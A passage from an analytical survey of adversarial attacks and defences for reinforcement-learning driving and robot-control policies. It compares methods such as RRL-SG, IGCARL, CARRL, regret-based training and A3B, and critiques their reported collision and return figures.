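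Under the Bayesian attack in normal traffic, OARL averaged 0.55 collisions, compared with 0.70 for SAC, 2.50 for DQN and 0.30 for PPO. PPO crashed least even though its decisions changed about 96 times as much as OARL's, so steadier decisions evidently do not always mean fewer collisions. In dense traffic, OARL averaged the fewest collisions, with 1.40 against 1.80 for both PPO and SAC, but the spread between evaluations was over one collision for each method. The attack may have been too weak to reveal differences between the methods.

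### A learned attacker and a safety mask

*Towards safe autonomous driving* replaces the Bayesian search with a second agent that learns its attacks while the policy trains. In *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) also train the attacker. Their method, RRL-SG (robust reinforcement learning with safety guarantees), lets the policy accelerate and brake as well as change lanes.

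The attacker network outputs a false observation that changes the policy's decision as much as possible. It also outputs weights over the five actions that minimise their average Q-value. The paper calls these weights a perturbation of the environment's dynamics, but in the formula they amount to picking the worst action. The weights enter the critic's target and favour states in which even a wrong action would be tolerable, much like the worst-case values of the Kyoto W-network.

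RRL-SG adds a safety mask, a rule that sets the probability of certain actions to zero. The rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's model for computing minimum distances between cars. If the car in front can stop within 25 metres and the car behind needs 70, the minimum gap is 45 metres. Below that gap, the mask blocks accelerating, and a similar test with a larger margin blocks unsafe lane changes. As printed, the rule also blocks braking when the car behind is too close, but blocking it could be the wrong choice if the car in front brakes hard.

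The table gives the average number of collisions in ten episodes. D3QN is a variant of Double DQN.

| Method | Normal traffic, no attack | Normal traffic, attack | Dense traffic, no attack | Dense traffic, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 1.02 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 |
| SAC | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 |
| OARL | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
| RRL-SG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

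The learned attacker makes PPO crash in nearly every episode. The earlier test used different policies and slightly different traffic, but the jump from 0.30 to 9.02 suggests that the Bayesian attack missed many vulnerabilities. OARL's decisions are fairly robust to the stronger attacker, but in dense traffic without an attack, OARL crashes three times as often as SAC. Like the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, OARL's constraint preserves the policy's mistakes.

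RRL-SG's zeros are harder to credit to adversarial training, because none of the other methods has the mask and the paper does not test RRL-SG without it. The mask may account for most of the difference. It is also unclear whether the mask uses the true or the falsified distances during an attack. If an attack can make a gap of 40 metres read as 60, a mask that relies on the false reading will permit the car to accelerate. He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees of safety to future work.

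The policies also drove a real vehicle, a small low-speed robot, across an empty laboratory space of 8 by 8 metres. The attack began halfway across. All five D3QN policies, all five SAC policies, four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies turned off course, while the five RRL-SG policies drove straight on. This is rare physical evidence that false observations can disturb a vehicle's steering. The test gives little evidence about collision avoidance, because there was nothing to hit and a policy that always drove straight would have passed.

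### Low reward without a crash

An attacker that minimises the driver's reward can have a similar lack of interest in collisions. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper of October 2025 led by researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University, gives its driver the reward

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - c,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is 15 m/s, and $c$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose a drive lasts 30 steps and, without an attack, the car travels at a steady 12 m/s. It earns 0.8 per step, or 24 in total, ignoring discounting. An attacker can choose between two plans:

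- It makes the car see an obstacle that isn't there, so the car stands still for the whole drive and earns 0.
- It lets the car drive normally for 15 steps and then causes a collision, so the car earns 15 × 0.8 − 1 = 11.

An attacker that minimises the driver's reward chooses the phantom obstacle, while one that earns a reward of 1 only for a collision chooses the crash. A driver trained only against the reward-minimising attacker would learn to keep moving past obstacles that might not be real, which may be the wrong behaviour to learn.

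A heavier penalty for crashing solves the problem only if it is large enough to account for attacks that often fail. In this example, any penalty above 12 makes a certain crash worse for the driver than the phantom obstacle. But with a penalty of 20, a plan that causes the crash half the time leaves the driver with −8 or 24, an average of 8, so the phantom obstacle still reduces its reward more. A larger penalty would fix this but could make the driver timid. The lane-change reward in OARL deducts only 0.1 for a collision, the same as for a single step spent within 30 metres of the car ahead, although a crash also ends the episode and its later rewards.

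In the tests of RRL-SG, the attack sharply reduced PPO's return but had a fairly small effect on its safety. When He and colleagues moved the highway policies to a motorway on-ramp, the attack cut PPO's average speed from 16.90 to 3.36 and its return by 39%. PPO still merged without a collision in 91% of episodes, compared with 98% without the attack.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The Beijing researchers also criticise attackers that optimise each perturbation for its immediate effect, which they call myopic. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s. At its maximum braking of 7.6 m/s², it can stop within 6.6 metres. Five slightly false observations then make it speed up to 15 m/s, which increases its stopping distance to 14.8 metres. If an oncoming car now appears 10 metres ahead, a crash is unavoidable. None of the five observations was dangerous on its own, so an attacker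 looking for an immediate collision would have no reason to choose them.

A learned attacker such as ATLA's plans over the whole drive but minimises reward rather than trying to cause safety violations such as collisions. He, Huang and Lv (2024) present a defence-aware method, DARRL, in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*. Its attacker tries to cause safety violations but considers only one time step, and they report that it combines Bayesian optimisation with FGSM. The driver maximises return while keeping both the change in its policy and the safety cost under attack within fixed limits. They tested the method on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection.

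Their own method, IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning), uses an attacker that plans ahead to cause a crash. The game is general-sum because the attacker's and driver's rewards no longer add up to zero. The attacker earns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and it learns with SAC at a discount of 0.99. A collision ten steps away is therefore still worth about 0.90 now, so training favors attacks that set up a later crash.

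At each step the attacker observes the true situation and outputs an acceleration $a^{adv}$ that it wants the car to adopt. A gradient search of 50 steps then looks for a perturbation $\delta$, within the budget, that minimises

$$\left\| a^{adv} - \pi(o+\delta)\right\|^2 .$$

PA-AD works similarly but has a different goal. The printed update adds the gradient of this distance when it should subtract it, probably a misprint like the one in the Kyoto equations.

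### Two constraints on the driver

The driver trains on the falsified observations and maximises its own reward of speed minus collisions, subject to two limits:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q^{adv}_i(o,a)\Big] \le 0.01, \qquad \mathbb E\big[\lVert \pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\big] \le 0.01 .$$

Here $o$ is the clean observation, $o'$ is the perturbed observation, and $a$ is the driver's action on $o$. As in OARL, training adjusts a multiplier for each limit.

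The first limit is new. It uses $Q^{adv}$, the attacker's critic, which predicts how likely and how near a collision is. A driver trained only under attack may misjudge ordinary traffic, for instance by accelerating when a clean observation shows a car approaching. The limit discourages this by requiring $Q^{adv}$ to be low for the driver's actions on clean observations. The second limit is the familiar requirement that actions be steady. If the method scales accelerations to between −1 and 1, it allows a typical change of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s².

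The attacker's critic is a questionable measure of risk because it learns what happens when the attacker requests an acceleration, which the car may not carry out. Suppose the attacker requests full acceleration into the path of an oncoming car, but no perturbation within the budget can induce it, and the car always brakes. The critic correctly learns that this request leads to no collision. But the driver's constraint uses the same value to judge the risk of actually accelerating, so full acceleration appears safe. This can happen more often as the driver becomes more robust.

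Using the lower of the two critics' estimates adds to the problem. In TD3 the minimum is cautious because it guards against overrating an action. Here the estimates measure danger, so the maximum would be the cautious choice. If the estimates are 0.005 and 0.2, the action passes because the lower one is used.

### Collisions in an unprotected left turn

In the experiment, a car turns left across oncoming traffic in SUMO, and the policy controls only its acceleration. The policy observes the car's speed and heading, and the relative speeds and headings of the six nearest vehicles. The table shows the percentage of 200 test episodes that ended in a collision under each of four perturbation budgets. SAC-Lag and FNI are safe reinforcement learning methods, which limit dangerous behaviour but assume that observations are unperturbed.

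| Method | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| SAC | 0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| TD3 | 22.3 | 34.4 | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 0 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 92.3 |
| FNI | 0 | 9.6 | 49.8 | 93.0 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 |

The most useful result for anyone building such a system is that the safe methods perform very badly under attack. Training a policy to avoid collisions with accurate sensors does almost nothing to prepare it for false readings. IGCARL has the fewest collisions at the two larger attack budgets, and without an attack it drives only about 4% slower than the fastest method.

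The paper's main claim is that IGCARL improves the success rate by "at least 27.9%". This is the relative improvement over DARRL at the largest budget, where IGCARL completes 87.2% of turns and DARRL 68.2%, a difference of 19 percentage points. At the smallest budget, plain SAC, SAC-Lag and DARRL all do better than IGCARL.

In the last two columns, IGCARL's collisions fall by half as the attack budget grows from 0.03 to 0.05. But a given policy's worst case cannot improve with a larger budget, because any perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. Either the researchers trained a separate policy for each budget, or the attacker at 0.05 missed attacks that the one at 0.03 had found.

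IGCARL also has an advantage over the other methods in these tests because it was trained against the same kind of attacker. The researchers tried random noise and a simple gradient attack too, but for these they report only how far the actions moved. That isn't enough to judge safety, since TD3's actions moved the least of any baseline's under the gradient attack, yet it crashed in three quarters of episodes in the main tests at the largest attack budget.

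The experiments also do not settle whether training against an attacker that aims to cause crashes works better. Testing this would require training a second driver, with the same constraints, against a reward-minimising attacker that also plans ahead, and the paper has no such comparison. The argument for crash-seeking attackers is logically convincing, but IGCARL's advantage could come from its constraints.

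### Saving attacks for the dangerous moments

The same group's next method limits how often the attacker may act. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that danger in driving is concentrated in a few moments, and that a policy trained under constant attack learns to be needlessly cautious the rest of the time. They call their method CARRL, but it is unrelated to Everett and colleagues' method of the same name.

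At every step the attacker decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration to aim for. It knows how many attacks it has left and what the driver would do with a clean observation, and it again earns a reward only for safety-critical failures such as collisions. Training ignores the target acceleration on steps without an attack, so that the attacker isn't credited or blamed for a choice that had no effect on the car.

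When attacks are rare, the driving policy has few examples of them to learn from. CARRL therefore stores attacked and ordinary experience in separate memories and rebalances them for training. It also applies its limit on policy changes only to attacked steps. If an attacker disturbs 3 of 30 steps and each disturbance changes the policy by 0.1, the average change is 0.1 over the attacked steps but only 0.01 over all steps, which looks harmless.

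With the default traffic and budget, CARRL collided in 3.67% of episodes, which Wei and colleagues describe as 46.1% fewer than the baselines. That implies a baseline rate of about 6.8%, or an absolute reduction of about three percentage points. They report at least 22.66% fewer collisions in every condition they tried.

CARRL was trained on occasional attacks, but under continuous attacks, which act like a sensor that is always slightly off, it matched the success rate of the best existing methods and had 26.83% fewer collisions. This supports the idea that the timing of attacks in training matters more than their number, though so far only for a simulated car that controls only its acceleration.

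## Minimising regret instead of maximising the worst value

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent needless caution by attacking the driver less often. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) blame the training objective instead. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that a policy that maximises its worst-case value sacrifices too much performance when it isn't attacked. They mainly criticise WocaR-RL and CARRL, the decision rule of Everett and colleagues. In an earlier version, *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they warn that maximising worst-case value can be "too conservative to be useful".

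They also share the concern that policies trained on generated attacks resist only the kind they have seen, citing PA-ATLA as an example. Random noise with a budget of 0.15 cut a PA-ATLA policy's return from 3,449 to 1,564 on Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 on Half-Cheetah, while their own policies lost less than 2%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the noise on Hopper was twice as large as the budget in Liang and colleagues' tests. On Half-Cheetah the budgets match, but Liang and colleagues, who report the same clean return, found no attack that pushed PA-ATLA below 3,840, even though they also tried random noise.

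According to Belaire and colleagues, penalties that keep actions steady have a different weakness, because they make successful attacks rarer but no less harmful. In one highway test, an attacker that chose when to attack made six attempts, presumably per drive, and changed RADIAL's action in 5% of them. RADIAL still scored only 4.16, compared with about 22 without an attack. These figures are inconsistent. At a 5% success rate, six attempts would change an average of 0.3 actions per drive, so at least 70% of drives should have been undisturbed. The average score should then be around 15 or higher, unless disturbed drives score far below zero. The paper calls the data "an example set", so the figures may come from selected drives.

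### A policy compared with itself

Belaire and colleagues do not use "regret" in its usual sense of a shortfall against the best choice in hindsight. They mean the gap between a policy's value with true observations and the same policy's value under an adversary $\mu$:

$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z) = V^{\pi}(z) - V^{\pi,\mu}(z),$$

where $z$ is the observation the policy receives. The ideal policy minimises the largest regret that any permitted adversary can cause.

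The two meanings of regret can select different policies. Suppose policy A earns 10 on clean observations and 6 under attack, and policy B earns 7 and 5.5. If regret is the drop under attack, A's is 4 and B's is 1.5, so minimising it selects B, although A is better in both conditions. Minimising ordinary regret selects A, which has no shortfall in either condition. Maximising the worst value, the aim the paper criticises, also selects A, because 6 is more than 5.5.

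An extreme case is a car that never moves. If its reward is speed minus a penalty for collisions, and nobody hits it, it earns 0 with or without an attack. Its regret is therefore zero, the lowest possible when attacks can only reduce the reward.

### Adding up regret one step at a time

Minimising the largest regret directly is impractical. There can be infinitely many adversaries to check, and the objective doesn't break down into one-step problems as the Bellman equation does. Belaire and colleagues therefore use an approximation, cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

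$$\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z) = R(z,\pi(z)) - \min_{s\in N(z)} R(s,\pi(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z')\big].$$

$N(z)$ contains the states within the perturbation budget of the observation. Suppose passing close to a lorry earns a reward of 1, or 0 if the lorry is slightly nearer than it looks, while a wider and slower pass earns 0.8 either way. The close pass has a one-step regret of 1 and the wide pass has none, so a car that minimises regret chooses the wide pass.

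The formula compares immediate rewards rather than values, and it computes the next state $z'$ as if the observation were correct. A small error that causes a crash several steps later therefore counts only if the car's expected route also comes close to a crash. In the Kyoto pedestrian task, where the reward is the same at every step, the difference in rewards would be zero almost everywhere. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for sparse or similar rewards. In Pong, their DQN-style method scored 14 of 21 points under attack, while WocaR-RL scored at least 18.7.

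That method, RAD-DRN, trains a network to predict the CCER of each action and takes the action with the lowest predicted CCER. A second DQN then trains for 500 episodes to make the policy less conservative. It learns to choose between the action with the highest value and the one with the lowest regret, using the utility $V - \beta\,\delta_{\text{CCER}}$.

RAD-PPO adapts PPO, which normally reinforces actions that bring more return than the policy's average. RAD-PPO's printed formula instead reinforces actions with less regret than average and has no term for return. The code probably includes a return term, since the group's next paper lists a robustness weight of 0.2 for RAD-PPO.

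Unlike these two methods, RAD-CHT perturbs observations during training, using attacks generated by a hierarchy of opponents. At level 0, the driver and attacker act at random, and at each later level both respond to a mixture of the levels below. The level-3 driver, for example, responds to a mixture of 20% level-0, 40% level-1 and 40% level-2 attackers.

### Four simulated roads

The driving tests use highway-env, a set of simple traffic simulations. The policy receives the positions, speeds and headings of its own car and those nearby, and earns its score by staying in the fast lane without crashing. One attacker learns to shift the reported position of a nearby vehicle, and another uses PGD. Each can act on every second step. Each table cell gives the score without an attack, then the lower of the two scores under attack.

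| Method | Highway | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 24.9 / 3.7 | 14.8 / 7.0 | 9.6 / 9.0 | 9.9 / 1.3 |
| PPO | 22.8 / 13.6 | 11.1 / 10.2 | 10.3 / 9.1 | 9.3 / 3.6 |
| CARRL | 24.4 / 4.9 | 12.6 / 12.0 | 9.8 / 5.9 | 8.0 / 7.5 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 / 2.4 | 14.9 / 11.0 | 10.3 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 2.4 |
| WocaR-RL | 21.5 / 6.2 | 14.9 / 11.7 | 6.8 / 6.1 | 10.0 / 3.3 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 / 18.8 | 14.9 / 11.8 | 10.4 / 9.2 | 10.0 / 9.7 |
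| RAD-PPO | 21.0 / 20.0 | 13.9 / 11.7 | 9.2 / 9.0 | 9.9 / 9.6 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 / 21.1 | 14.7 / 13.0 | 9.8 / 9.1 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

On the highway, RAD-CHT loses about 3% of its score under attack, whereas WocaR-RL loses 71%. At the roundabout, plain DQN and PPO perform about as well under attack as the regret methods. CARRL scored 9.75 there against the trained attacker, while Belaire and colleagues' best method scored 9.33, which contradicts their claim that all three of their methods beat every other defence on all four roads.

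The table only partly supports the complaint about caution. CARRL loses clean score on the merge and at the intersection, as does WocaR-RL at the roundabout. On the highway, however, CARRL has a higher clean score than RAD-PPO and RAD-CHT but collapses under attack. The aim of maximising the worst-case value can't be at fault for that collapse, because a policy that really had the highest worst-case value would, by definition, do at least as well in the worst case as any regret-trained policy facing the same attacks. CARRL and WocaR-RL must have fallen short of that value here, perhaps because of loose bounds, a poor critic, or attacks about 20% larger than those assumed in training.

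At the intersection, RAD-CHT closely resembles policy B. Its reward barely drops under attack, but RAD-DRN earns more than twice as much both with and without the attack.

RAD-PPO's advantage over WocaR-RL on the simulated robots depends on the attack. On Hopper, RAD-PPO's return under MAD was 2,783 and WocaR-RL's was 1,510. Under PA-AD, which the group tested only in its next paper, the two methods' returns were within about 2% of each other on all four robots. The WocaR-RL baseline was also weak, with a clean return on Half-Cheetah of 3,993, compared with the 6,032 Liang and colleagues had reported for their own version. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much caution reduces return.

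### A belief about the true state

CCER assumes the worst nearby state at every step. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace this minimum with a belief $b$, a probability for each state that could lie behind the observation. Adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is

$$V(s_o) - U(b),$$

where $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if the observation $s_o$ is true and nobody attacks, and $U(b)$ is its value under attack given the belief. Its step-by-step approximation, C-ACoE, adds up the differences between the reward at $s_o$ and the average reward under $b$. If the car believes there is a 30% chance that the lorry is too close, the narrow pass has a one-step error of 0.3, whereas CCER would count a full point.

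The approximation differs from the true error by at most $\gamma K\,\Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the largest value of any state and $\Xi$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between two predictions of the next observation, one that takes $s_o$ as true and one that allows for the attack. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 1, $K$ can be 10, so even $\Xi = 0.1$ gives a bound of 9. A second version of the bound uses a less strict measure of distance but requires the value to change smoothly between similar states, which it doesn't do close to a collision.

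A proper belief would combine each new observation with the previous belief by Bayes' rule, which needs a model of the traffic and of the attacker. Belaire and colleagues use the current observation alone. Their simpler method, A2B, gives more weight to states in which the policy would have acted differently. A3B scores each candidate state $s$ by how well the observation would serve an attacker there:

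$$z(s) = \frac{D_{KL}\big(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}{D_{KL}\big(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}, \qquad b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}.$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the strongest perturbation that 50 steps of PGD can find. A state $s$ gets a low score if a far more disruptive false image was available there, because an attacker would probably have used it.

The idea is sensible, but the formula makes little use of it. If PGD finds the strongest perturbation, no score can exceed 1, so the most likely state gets at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the least likely. With the ten sampled states in the experiments, every probability lies between about 4% and 23%. A3B therefore mostly averages over the neighbourhood. In both methods, the observation itself gets the lowest possible weight because the policy's action there hasn't changed. The paper criticises game-theoretic methods for assuming that an adversary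 is always present, yet neither belief includes a probability that the sensor is right.

Using a single observation also wastes information. Suppose the attacker can shift a pedestrian's reported distance by 1 metre, and the pedestrian moves at most 0.15 metres between frames. A reading of 11.8 metres puts the true distance between 10.8 and 12.8. If the previous reading was 10, the pedestrian was at most 11 metres away then and is at most 11.15 away now, so the range shrinks from 2 metres to 0.35. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues more generally that a policy with access to past observations can earn more reward than any memoryless one, because it can detect patterns in the attack. When Belaire and colleagues gave A3B a memory of two observations, its highway score under MAD rose from 24.2 to 25.2, but its return on Half-Cheetah barely changed.

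### What the belief improves

A3B had higher clean scores than RAD-PPO on all four roads, and its lowest scores under attack were also higher: 22.6 on the highway, 14.9 on the merge, 10.2 at the roundabout and 9.7 at the intersection. However, Belaire and colleagues reprint most of the rival methods' scores from their earlier paper, with the same standard deviations but different descriptions of the attacks. WocaR-RL's highway score of 6.15 is listed under the trained attacker in one paper and under MAD in the other. Its score under PGD is 6.19 in both papers, although the stated attack budget changes from 3/255 to 0.1. It is therefore unclear whether A3B faced the same attacks as its rivals.

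The robot tests under PA-AD are better evidence because the researchers trained the attacker against each finished policy. A3B's returns were 8% higher than WocaR-RL's on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, 15% higher on Ant and 27% higher on Walker2d. However, the attackers trained for only 500 episodes, and the paper describes no search over attacker settings like the one Liang and colleagues ran.

A method called Protected did better than A3B on all four robots after adapting to the attacker over ten complete episodes. Belaire and colleagues rule Protected out for cars because a car can't wait until after a crash to adapt. That objection is fair, but it leaves open whether a car could adapt within a single drive.

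### The two policies again

The later method does not minimise the error alone. It maximises clean value minus $\lambda$ times the error, with $\lambda = 0.2$ in the experiments. Policy A then scores 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 and policy B scores 7 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 6.7, so the objective picks A. Rearranging it shows why:

$$V - \lambda\,(V-U) = (1-\lambda)\,V + \lambda\,U.$$

For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of clean and attacked value, so a policy that is worse in both conditions can never score highest. Above 1, the weight on clean value turns negative, and at $\lambda = 1.2$ A and B tie. RAD-DRN's utility has the same form, so it also ranks A higher as long as $\beta$ is below 1.2. The paper describes $\beta$ only as a constant decimal and doesn't give its value. RAD-PPO and RAD-CHT, as printed, lack this guarantee.

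The rearranged objective is also very close to WocaR-RL's, since both balance ordinary value against value under attack. In practice, the methods differ in how they estimate value under attack, so the case against maximising the worst value applies mainly to methods that ignore ordinary value.

Training does not always achieve what the formula promises. Belaire and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on Half-Cheetah:

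| $\lambda$ | Clean return | Return under MAD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,620 | 4,897 | 723 |
| 0.2 | 5,538 | 4,986 | 552 |
| 0.3 | 4,994 | 4,731 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 4,286 | 4,021 | 265 |

The policy trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ has a much smaller gap than the one trained with 0.1, but like policy B, it performs worse in both conditions. If the gap under MAD is used as a proxy for the error, the $\lambda = 0.5$ policy scores lower even on its own objective, with 4,154 against 5,259. The training signal, C-ACoE, is computed from immediate rewards and a rough belief, and weighting it more heavily evidently pushed the policy towards steady rewards rather than high ones.

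## What the robustness tests measure and miss

Belaire and colleagues cut an undefended DQN's highway score by 85%. In *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), an undefended DQN lost about 3% when attacked on a road from the same family of simulators. Both results can be correct because the attacks differed. The 85% drop comes from the more damaging of two attacks, one of which used an attacker trained to shift a nearby vehicle's reported position. The 3% drop comes from an attack that takes a single gradient step per observation, averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05.

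RoAd-RL is a software library for standardizing such tests. Its score is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, divided by the same area without an attack. If a policy keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and then declines steadily to zero at 0.05, it scores 0.75. A policy that loses a quarter of its return at every budget above zero scores almost the same, although its return never falls to zero.

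An attack budget is also hard to interpret without its norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. In RoAd-RL, an attack on DQN may shift each of the 25 numbers that describe the traffic by up to 0.05. For SAC, the limit of 0.05 applies to the total length of the change. Shifting all 25 numbers by 0.05 gives a length of 0.05 × √25 = 0.25, so the attack on DQN can make changes up to five times as long. SAC's highway score of 1.00 therefore can't be fairly compared with DQN's 0.97.

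PGD is nominally a stronger attack than FGSM, but it does not always do more damage. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, ten-step PGD lowered SAC's score to 0.590, while FGSM lowered it only to 0.967. For DQN, FGSM did more damage, with a score of 0.793 compared with 0.848 under PGD. RoAd-RL's default PGD step size may explain this reversal. Each step is a tenth of the budget, so PGD reaches the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps point the same way, whereas FGSM always reaches it in one step.

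PPO scored 1.000 on the highway in every combination of attack and defence. A car that ignored the traffic and always took the same action would also score 1.000. In LunarLander, PPO's score rose to between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the policy was so weak that random disturbances could improve it.

The benchmark has 115,200 test episodes but only six trained policies, one for each combination of algorithm and task. More episodes make each policy's score more precise, but they don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs. VALT's failed runs on Ant suggest that this variation can be large.

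### Filters that do more harm than the attack

The defences in RoAd-RL filter the policy's observations without changing the policy. One of them, temporal smoothing, averages the last three observations. It raised SAC's LunarLander score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, and the paper's abstract describes its performance as consistently strong. On the highway task, however, it cut SAC's score from 1.00 to about 0.54. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones cut the same score to between 0.15 and 0.17.

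Mohan and colleagues blame distorted observations. Delay is probably part of the problem. If a car makes one decision a second while closing on a lorry at 10 m/s, the average of its last three distance readings is 10 metres more than the current distance.

The tests may also overstate how well the filters would work against a real attacker. RoAd-RL computes each perturbation against the policy and applies the filter afterwards, so the attack doesn't account for the filter. An attacker who knew about the averaging could push three successive observations in the same direction.

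### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

All these scores depend on which attack the researchers chose. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced RADIAL, propose a test that does not generate perturbations at all. Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) asks which actions an attacker could cause and makes the policy take the worst of them. At each step, the test program

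1. computes a lower and an upper bound on every action's predicted value within the budget;
2. uses these bounds, much as WocaR-RL does, to collect the set $\Gamma(s)$ of actions that might come out on top;
3. carries out the action in $\Gamma(s)$ with the lowest Q-value on the true observation;
4. adds the reward to the total and moves on to the next state.

In the pedestrian example with a budget of 0.1, the set contains all three actions, so GWC sends the car straight on. With a budget of 0.05, the set no longer contains "straight", so GWC chooses "right" and loses half a point.

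The program follows a single path, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the drive. An exhaustive search, which Oikarinen and colleagues call Absolute Worst-Case Reward, follows every action in $\Gamma$ at every step. In a deterministic world, it gives a guaranteed lower bound on the return under attack, but the number of paths grows exponentially.

GWC gives no such guarantee. It can come out too low, because the bounds may admit actions that no perturbation can cause. It can also come out too high, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst outcome. In the earlier choice between steering left through a gap and going straight, the Q-values were 8.2 and 5.5. If an attacker can cause any action, GWC follows the lower-valued one, going straight, and the car ends up with 5.5. An attacker who instead let the car enter the gap and caused the mistake there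 would leave it with 2.8.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with the exhaustive search on the opening of Freeway, by checking whether the policy earned its first point within 80 frames. The two agreed at three of five budgets. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too optimistic in the remaining three. This was a fairly easy test because the policy was a RADIAL-DQN with 99.8% of its actions provably stable at the training budget, which left the exhaustive search few branches to follow.

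The following results use a budget of 1/255. A3C is an actor-critic method, tested here without a defence, and "penalty" is Zhang and colleagues' DQN defence.

| Policy and game | Clean | PGD | GWC | Actions proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| Penalty, RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
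| A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |

The penalty's RoadRunner scores, 44,300 under PGD and 0 under GWC, show that a PGD test can establish little, but they do not show that an attack could reduce the score to 0. For A3C the bounds gave no guarantees, so $\Gamma$ may have contained nearly every action, and GWC would then measure how badly the policy plays when made to pick its worst action. GWC also favours RADIAL, which trains the network to keep the bounds of different actions apart.

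GWC works only with discrete actions, so it could test the Kyoto car's three steering choices but not a continuous steering angle. Oikarinen and colleagues used a different test, MAD, for their simulated robots.

### A ranking that reversed

At a budget of 3/255 in RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scored 39,560 under PGD and the penalty method scored 20,170. Under the learned attacker PA-AD, which Liang and colleagues used at the same budget, the ranking reversed, with RADIAL-DQN scoring 1,290 and the penalty method 5,516. The two papers may have tested different trained networks, but RADIAL-DQN's drop is too large to dismiss easily.

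*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) cites a later attack that further lowered the performance of robust policies. The attack is temporally coupled, meaning that each perturbation is linked to the previous one. This link restricts the attacker, so if the budget stayed the same, the earlier, less restricted attacks must have missed perturbations at least as harmful.

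### An attacker who does not want a low return

Even a perfect search for the lowest return would miss some threats. An attacker might want a self-driving taxi to pass a particular shop. If the normal route has a value of 10 and the route past the shop 9.8, a taxi with a guaranteed worst-case value of 9.5 could still take the detour every time. The guarantee limits how much reward the taxi loses, but the attacker's gain doesn't depend on that loss.

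Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) call this a behaviour-targeted attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They give the similar example of making a car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion. Their attacker needs only recordings of the desired behaviour, not a formula for it or the policy's weights.

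The method treats the victim as part of the world. From the attacker's side, showing the false observation $\hat s$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The attacker can therefore learn the effects of false observations by trial and error. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour from the recordings. It outputs $D$, the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the victim, and the attacker's reward is $-\log D$. This reward rises from 0.11 when the behaviour is obviously the victim's ($D = 0.9$) to 0.69 when the discriminator cannot tell the two apart ($D = 0.5$). In the most restricted version, the attacker doesn't observe the victim's actions, and the discriminator compares successive states instead.

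The main experiments use a simulated robot arm and pairs of opposite tasks. For example, an arm that has learned to open a window faces an attacker who wants the window closed. The attacker can shift each number the arm observes by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Using 20 recorded episodes and without seeing the arm's actions, the attacker scored 4,036 on the window-closing task, compared with 4,543 for a policy trained on that task. Choosing each perturbation separately with projected gradient descent (PGD) scored only 1,666, despite full access to the arm's network. The reverse attack, opening a window with an arm trained to close it, mostly failed, scoring 557 out of 4,508. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours were too different.

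The next table gives the highest return that any of six attacks achieved on the attacker's task, so lower numbers mean a better defence. TDRT is the paper's own defence.

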